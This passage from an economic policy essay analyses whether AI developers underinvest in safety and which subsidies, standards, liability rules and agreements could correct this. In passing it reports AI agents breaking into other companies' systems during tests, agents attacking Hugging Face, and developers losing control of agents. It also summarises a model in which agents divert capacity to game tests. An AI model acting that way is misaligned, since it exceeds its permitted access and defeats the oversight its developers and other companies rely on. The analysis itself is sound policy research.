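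The break-ins don't show that developers chose too little care, either. Some accidents would happen even if developers took the socially optimal amount of care, because preventing the last few would cost more than the harm they do. Developers can also underinvest because they misjudge their own interests. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, argues that the company fixes problems only when they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. If he's right, OpenAI may have done less safety work than was in its own interest, and the spillover would not be the cause of that underinvestment.

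### Do developers respond to one another?

There is reasonable evidence that a rival's success changes how developers use their resources. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT after a new Google model beat OpenAI's on independent tests. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cites ten current and former employees who described a shift of resources from experimental research to the chatbot. OpenAI's chief research officer rejected that description and said that long-term research still used most of the company's compute. Even if the employees are right, the resources may not have come from safety work. Industry experts addressed safety directly in NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, saying that companies were taking shortcuts in safety testing to stay competitive, though one of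 these experts worked for a firm that sells safety audits.

Some of Anthropic's safety commitments depend on what its rivals do. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha describes a similar provision that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

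Developers whose safety investments are complements invest less when others do. Anthropic might do less when its rivals do less for this reason, since its safeguards may prevent less harm once people can turn to a less careful rival, as under the weakest-link rule. But it might also do so because it fears losing customers and influence to that rival, which is not complementarity in the sense of δ.

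Developers have also said they want to slow down together. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier". In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry slowdown (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Anthropic's chief executive followed with a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Under the plan, Anthropic would admit independent evaluators whatever others did, but limits on the pace of progress would need agreement among companies and, later, among governments. Altman promised to admit evaluators too.

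In a post about its measurements, Anthropic writes that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pace. This is perhaps the most direct evidence of a gap, because it means that what the company does now differs from what it would do under an agreement, which is close to the definition of an investment gap. The post doesn't give the size or direction of the shift, though presumably Anthropic means more safety work relative to other research.

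A wish to coordinate is still weak evidence that safety investment is too low. Competitors can gain from slowing down together even when their products are safe, because each then spends less on keeping up. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that the plan would require an exemption from US antitrust law, and that the only thing Anthropic had agreed to do alone was let others watch it.

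Developers' public statements are also weak evidence of what they will do. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay, and that it told investors its revenue depended on a continuous series of new models. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they had developed.

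### Pauses without an agreement

Yet developers have slowed down on their own. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes. Anthropic saw no need to pause at the time, but announced at the end of the month that it had paused some of its riskier training environments. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

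The clearest case came at the end of November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, calls six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A month earlier, thezvi had read Anthropic's public prospectus to mean that the company wouldn't slow down alone.

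The simplest race model, in which developers always gain more from unsafe development, doesn't predict these pauses. But the pauses are consistent with underinvestment, since developers in the ring also do some safety work without any agreement, though too little. Some of the richer race models also allow for restraint. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team can be careful if it is far enough ahead, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, rival firms hold back when the danger is great enough.

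The pauses also have more ordinary explanations. OpenAI learned from the July break-in that it could lose control of agents on its own research systems, and it used the August pause to secure those systems. Anthropic planned to use part of its delay to protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) from theft. A developer has good reason to do both even if it doesn't care about anyone else.

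Liability may matter too. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors people could sue it over harm from its models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, cited civil and criminal liability for rogue agents when he dismissed Amodei's concerns as a distraction.

A good reputation helps to recruit staff as well as customers. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, safety work wins recruits from rivals, which lowers r. Reputation with investors is a less convincing explanation of the November delay. Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days earlier, so the delay came too late to attract buyers for the offering. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced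 AI models to improve safety* also describes pressure from Wall Street as something the company has to manage alongside its safety values.

Governments have forced some release delays, and counting these as voluntary safety investments would overestimate how much developers choose to invest. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the White House told OpenAI in June not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, having already blocked Anthropic's Fable model over similar concerns about hacking.

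### Estimating the response

When two developers become more careful at about the same time, they may be responding to each other or to the same news. Suppose the two linked developers each go from 1.25 units of safety work to 1.5 after a widely reported accident. An outsider sees the same increase whether δ is 0 or 0.2. If δ is 0, the accident raised each developer's private return by 0.25. If δ is 0.2, the accident raised it by only 0.2, and complementarity added the other 0.05.

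Graber faced this problem with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Most of those on the message board joined within a day, as if each had encouraged the rest, but Graber concludes that they were reacting to the same public discoveries. In the basic version of the model, each additional attacker gives the others more reason to wait. The developers' restraint since July could have a similar explanation, because Amodei cites the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. If so, carelessness at OpenAI made Anthropic more cautious, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Anthropic's February policy.

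To separate the two explanations, an economist would look for an event that affected only one developer. The White House's actions in June come fairly close, because they briefly held back Anthropic's model but not OpenAI's. A change in OpenAI's safety work during that time might have been a response to Anthropic's delay. But OpenAI could probably see that its own model would be held back too, and neither company has published data on its safety work for those weeks.

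The links to estimate also far outnumber the available data. The nine companies in the AI Safety Index could have 72 one-way links among them, before counting contractors and software suppliers. The links change in response to risk, too. Anthropic, for example, is replacing other companies' software with its own, partly with Claude's help, which should make it less dependent on their safety work.

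Golub's test would avoid much of this, because it requires only knowing how much extra safety work each developer would do in return for extra work by another. Suppose developer A would accept up to two more weeks of delay for each week that B accepts, and B would accept up to one for each of A's. The spectral radius is then the square root of 2 × 1, or about 1.41. Since this is above 1, some joint delay would leave both better off. If A would accept only half a week for each of B's, the spectral radius would be about 0.71, and both would gain by moving slightly faster. Developers have said publicly that they would slow down if others did, but not by how much. They may also exaggerate, since they risk nothing by making a generous offer that nobody is likely to take up.

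## Which interventions would bring developers to the social optimum?

A subsidy would do it in the standard game, if it paid each developer what a unit of its safety work is worth to the others. Developer i stops investing where x_i = b + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j. For any network with a finite optimum, symmetric or not, the optimum is

x_i = b + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j + δ Σ_j g_ji x_j

The last sum is the benefit of i's extra unit to the developers that depend on it, which i ignores. A subsidy of s_i per unit raises i's private return from b to b + s_i, so i chooses the optimal amount if

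s_i = δ Σ_j g_ji x_j

with every x_j at its optimal level. For the five-developer networks, this gives the following rates.

| Network | Developer | Investment without subsidy | Subsidy per unit | Investment with subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Each | 1.25 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Complete | Each | 1.67 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Star | Centre | 1.46 | 0.57 | 2.14 |
| Star | Outer | 1.15 | 0.21 | 1.43 |
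| One-way, four customers | Provider | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.46 |
| One-way, four customers | Customer | 1.10 | 0 | 1.15 |

The subsidy costs far more than the welfare it creates. In the ring, each developer would receive 0.56 for a net gain of 0.05, and most of the money is a transfer. A regulator could recover it through a fixed fee, or pay only for safety work above the pre-subsidy level of 1.25, which would cost 0.14 per developer. But developers who expected that baseline would have a reason to do less safety work before the subsidy began.

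To set the rates, a regulator must know δ, who depends on whom, and how much safety work each dependent would do at the optimum. It can avoid calculating the optimum by tying each developer's rate to the safety work its dependents actually do. In the ring, it would pay a developer, for each unit of safety work, 0.1 times its neighbours' combined safety work. The rate starts at 0.25 and rises to 0.33 as each developer's investment rises to 1.67.

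The regulator would still need to know δ, and guessing too high is worse than guessing too low. If δ is 0.1 but the regulator believes it is 0.05, it pays a subsidy of 0.125 per unit, investment rises to 1.41, and developers get about 60% of the possible gain. If the regulator believes δ is 0.15, it pays 0.75 per unit, each developer invests 2.19 units, and payoffs fall to 0.75, below the 0.78 that developers get without a subsidy.

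Other externalities also change the rate. Setting the pure spillover θ to 0.5 raises the rate in the ring from 0.33 to 1.67. If safety work also shifts 0.4 of profit per unit to rivals, the rate rises by another 0.4. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* derives similar charges for very large networks and proves that, under a mild technical condition, the social optimum is the corrected game's only equilibrium.

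The subsidy also needs a definition of safety work. Most definitions would have covered the 2026 tests in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

### When developers underestimate the risk

The analysis so far has assumed that the regulator and the developers agree about the danger. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm its product will do to others.

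Suppose a product earns its developer 10 per user. The regulator expects it to cause 12 in harm to other people per user, but the developer expects only 6. If the developer must pay for whatever harm occurs, it expects a profit of 4 per user and releases the product, although the regulator expects a net loss of 2.

A tax fixed in advance can prevent this release, because the regulator can take all the revenue from a product that it considers harmful. It works less well for controlling how many people try the product first. An optimistic developer thinks a test will probably lead to a profitable release, so it tests on too many people. The right tax would depend on the developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

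Guerreiro and colleagues show that direct rules achieve the social optimum in their model. The regulator either permits immediate release or requires a test with a limited number of users, then approves or withdraws the product based on the results. But they define the optimum by society's beliefs, so the same rules would hold back a good product if the developer's optimism were justified. Limiting the number of users also offers little protection against an AI model that escapes during the test.

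### Minimum standards

A minimum standard requires less money than a subsidy, and because safety investments are complements, it also leads developers it doesn't cover to invest somewhat more. If a regulator requires only the developer at the centre of the star to invest 2.14 units, the outer developers raise their investment from 1.15 to 1.21, still well short of the optimal 1.43. This achieves about 60% of the possible welfare gain. The outer developers get all of the gain, while the centre's payoff falls by 0.18, so the centre will probably oppose the rule.

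Requiring the same minimum of all developers can waste effort when they differ. If everyone in the one-way network must do 1.46 units of safety work, the optimal amount for the provider, total welfare falls from 2.92 to 2.83, because the customers' extra work protects nobody else and costs them more than it saves. The best common minimum, about 1.19 units, achieves only 56% of the gain from separate standards. Nagaraj and Lee's simulated mandate, which cut expected harm by 39.1%, set a separate minimum for each firm.

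A minimum safety standard is more wasteful when one developer's work can protect everyone. If five companies each have to develop a test for the same fault, the industry pays five times for one test. A minimum standard is better suited to weakest-link problems, where one careless developer undoes the others' work, as long as it also covers that developer. A standard that covers only downstream companies can backfire if their provider responds by doing less safety work.

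### When a public commitment is enough

In the weakest-link game, developers hold back only if they doubt one another, so a credible public commitment to invest is enough to bring them to the social optimum. Developers can make this commitment less risky by promising to invest only if all the others make the same promise, since nobody risks investing for nothing. A regulator could also promise to refund the cost to anyone who invests while others don't. If developers believe the promise, they all invest and the regulator never has to pay.

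Mengesha proposes a public registry that could support such commitments. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in specified emergencies, what would trigger those actions and what resources they had set aside. The registry would check for gaps and incompatible plans. Each company would know more about what the others intend, but not about how much risk is too much. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which investment collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe lay.

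Commitments alone don't work in the ring, where a developer that promised to invest 1.67 units would gain 0.056 by investing only 1.33 while the others kept their word. Mengesha suggests bonds that companies forfeit if they fail to act as promised. In the ring, a bond of more than 0.056 would make the promise worth keeping, but only if someone could prove a breach.

### Liability and its limits

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. If developers A and B each had to compensate the other for accident losses, a unit of safety work would save the developer doing it $16 million instead of $10 million, and both would do the optimal eight units.

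Liability gives a company less incentive to prevent harm that it couldn't pay for. If an accident would do $100 billion of harm and the company responsible could pay only $20 billion, safety work that lowered the chance of the accident by one percentage point would be worth $1 billion to society but would save the company only $200 million in expected liability. Takata, which supplied carmakers with defective airbags, filed for bankruptcy, and the carmakers had to cover some of the cost of the recalls.

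Insurance spreads the cost of accidents, but Naghizadeh and Liu point out that insured companies have less reason to protect themselves unless the insurer inspects them. Insurers also depend on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time, but a fault in a widely used base model could produce claims from all of them at once.

When one failure causes another, a court also has to decide how much of the damage the first company should pay. *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman, 2024) models a chain in which each company invests to avoid failing, and a failure by one makes every later company fail too. Under the efficient rule, the first company to fail pays for the losses its failure added. It pays its immediate customer's loss in full, plus each later loss multiplied by the probability that every company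 in between would otherwise have succeeded.

Suppose a model maker's failure costs the app maker $10 million, the app maker's failure costs the agent operator $20 million, and the operator's failure costs its customers $50 million. With efficient investment, the app maker would succeed 90% of the time and the operator 80%, if nobody before them had failed. One version of the efficient rule divides the losses as follows, in millions of dollars:

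| First to fail | Model maker pays | App maker pays | Agent operator pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | 64 | 6 | 10 |
| App maker | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Agent operator | 0 | 0 | 50 |

If the model maker fails, losses total $80 million. If it succeeds, the other two still cause an expected $16 million of losses, so its failure adds $64 million.

Charging the first company to fail for the entire loss can cause extreme overinvestment in prevention. Gudmundsson and colleagues construct a chain in which nearly all the loss occurs at the last company. With ten companies and a final loss of 1, each company would face a bill of about 1 if it failed first, so each spends almost 1 on prevention. Together they spend almost 10 to avoid a loss of 1.

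To apply the rule, a court must know the losses and how investment affects the chance of failure, but it doesn't have to observe anyone's investment. The rule also assumes that every company can pay. A model maker with $20 million can't pay $64 million, so for a large accident, underpayment is likely to matter more than the risk of overinvestment.

### Letting developers propose the prices

Naghizadeh and Liu designed a mechanism for a regulator that doesn't know developers' costs or benefits. It works through an exchange of messages:

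1. Each developer proposes an investment level for every developer, including itself, and a set of prices for their safety work.
2. The regulator averages the proposed investments, and developers carry out the result.
3. The regulator calculates each developer's prices from the proposals of the next two developers on a list, so nobody can set its own.
4. A developer may owe an extra charge if its proposed investments differ from those of the next developer on the list.

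All payments sum to zero. In equilibrium, everyone proposes the same investments and the extra charges fall to zero. Each developer then pays for others' safety work at a price equal to what another unit is worth to it, so it wants exactly the optimal amount. In the ring, each developer would receive 0.17 per unit from each neighbour at such prices, which adds up to the subsidy of 0.33. Naghizadeh and Liu leave open how the exchange of messages would reach an equilibrium, and the regulator would still have to check that developers did the work.

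Getting developers to take part is harder, because a developer that stays out still benefits from the others' safety work. Suppose there are ten developers, and each has an expected loss that starts at 1 and falls by 63% with every unit of safety work done by any of them. The cheapest developer spends 0.5 per unit and charges nothing extra to share its work, while the next cheapest spends 0.6. If all ten join the mechanism, the cheapest developer does all the work, about 3 units, and the others reimburse 90% of its spending. Its unreimbursed spending and expected loss add up to 0.20. If it stays out, the second cheapest does 2.7 units for the other nine, and the outsider's expected loss is only 0.07, with no spending of its own.

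These numbers replace Naghizadeh and Liu's example, which mistakenly lets the outsider do a negative amount of safety work. Their conclusion still holds, and *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) generalises it. No system of taxes can achieve the social optimum in every security game while keeping participation voluntary and never requiring the regulator to add money. A government must therefore be prepared to compel participation, pay for it or accept less than the optimum.

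Yan and colleagues keep participation voluntary and the budget balanced, then look for the best outcome that leaves nobody worse off. But they compare each participant's payoff with its payoff without a scheme, which is an easier test to pass than a comparison with its payoff from staying out while others take part. In the ring, each developer gets 0.78 without a scheme and 0.83 if everyone invests the optimal amount. A developer that stays out gets 0.89 if the other four keep investing 1.67, but slightly less than 0.833 if they cut back to what is best for the four of them. A scheme is therefore more stable if its members make clear that they will invest less when others refuse to join.

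### Would less investment in AI help?

A regulator that can't increase safety work might try to limit AI itself. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. The agents divert some of it from useful work to unauthorised tasks, such as gaming a test. The more they divert, the greater the chance of an accident that destroys part of the whole economy's output.

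In a one-sector economy, Pinter finds that a small coordinated cut in AI capacity raises welfare under fairly general conditions. Each firm ignores the effect of its capacity on the common risk. That risk also makes agents divert more, because it lowers the expected return to useful work but not the reward for gaming the test. Firms also ignore that their joint expansion raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable. In one example, each firm installs 1 unit of capacity, but welfare is highest at about 0.86.

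The result can reverse when there are two sectors. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61% of capacity in one sector and 0.25% in the other. Expanding the second sector makes the first sector's product relatively scarce and raises its price, which draws the first sector's agents back to useful work. A small charge on capacity in the first sector therefore raises welfare, while the same charge in the second lowers it. A charge on both raises welfare, as it does in all 27 variations Pinter tried. The reversal disappears if customers can easily substitute one product for the other.

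Spending more on checking what agents do, a form of safety investment, doesn't always help in this model either. When all firms check more, useful output and wages rise, which offsets part of the benefit. Shifting a little money from AI capacity to checking does raise welfare, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful output.

The model is about firms that use AI, so it's only indirect evidence about limits on training new AI models. Its parameters are also mostly illustrative. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that common risk adds very little to this. If those answers are roughly right, the case for a general limit depends mainly on the chance that conditions will get worse.

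### Mergers, shared research and agreements on pace

If the five developers in the ring merged, the new company would take into account how safety work in each part of the business benefits the others, and it would do 1.67 units in each part. If only two neighbours merged, they would each raise their investment from 1.25 to 1.41 units, and the others would barely change theirs. This would close only 17% of the gap between total safety work without a merger and the total under a full merger.

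The usual antitrust objection to a merger is that the merged company could charge more and innovate less. The merged company would also still ignore harm to the public, so it would do 1.67 units of safety work even when including that harm raises the optimum to 10. In Pinter's model, putting many firms' AI agents under one controller can make diversion rarer or more common, because the controller considers both the shared risk and the firms' wage bill.

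Companies could instead stay independent and hire one provider to handle safety for all of them. That provider would take into account how each client's safety affects the others. But *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* describes earlier work in which companies would outsource security this way only when there were few of them. That may not rule it out for a handful of leading AI developers, though a failure at the provider could affect them all.

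Shared safety research raises fewer objections. Suppose a new testing method costs 3 to develop and is worth 1 to each of five developers. None would develop it alone, but if they split the cost, each would pay 0.6 and gain a net 0.4. Under the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and a venture that notifies the government faces lower damages if it loses an antitrust case. Partners can verify a published method by using it. But a developer that refuses to contribute could use it too, so public funding may be necessary. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so sharing it could speed up the race. For example, training on human feedback made chatbots better behaved and easier to sell.

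Agreements to limit the pace of development, which developers have called for, are harder to reconcile with antitrust law because they can raise profits without making anyone safer. A government could answer this objection by setting the limit itself, or by exempting agreements that restrict only dangerous work and are open to outside inspection. Such agreements should be judged by how much harm they prevent.

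Verification can deter cheating even if it is delayed. In the ring, a developer that breaks an agreement on 1.67 units gains 0.056 per period until the others find out. If they then abandon the agreement, the developer loses 0.052 per period from then on. At a discount rate of 10% a year, cheating would benefit the developer only if it went undetected for almost seven years. This argument is much weaker for a race with a decisive prize, where a few months of secret progress might settle the outcome before anyone could respond.

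### Laws and accords in force or on the way

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is mainly a public commitment. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an external auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work. The controls should also stop models from breaking into other systems, so the accord addresses one of the ways developers harm one another.

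The accord isn't legally enforceable and sets no minimum level of safety work. It could be enough if developers only needed reassurance about one another, but a weakest-link problem requires everyone to take part. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. No Chinese or European developer signed either, and the accord doesn't bind the testing contractors and app makers that connect the signatories to other companies.

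Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits with very different levels of safety. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, since October, administration officials have met the companies and set a deadline for the external audit requirement.

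The European Union has enforceable standards for general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order their withdrawal and impose fines. These rules resemble the second stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' policy, except that developers don't need approval before release. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. That is more than the nearly $800 million that a six-week delay might cost on the earlier assumptions.

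The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to developers that offer them in the EU. A company that builds on someone else's model comes under these rules only if it changes the model substantially. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission expects developers of the most capable models to manage risks from the start of training, but it is unclear how far its powers would extend to a break-in during an internal test.

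Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. Audits can help enforce standards and commitments, and a yearly check would be frequent enough to deter cheating in the ring, though perhaps not in a close race. However, a state has little power over developers that do no business there, and an audit of one company won't necessarily reveal which other companies its failures would harm. If auditors recorded the models, contractors and software that developers share, they could begin to show which developers depend on one another, which a regulator needs to know to set subsidies or separate minimum standards.
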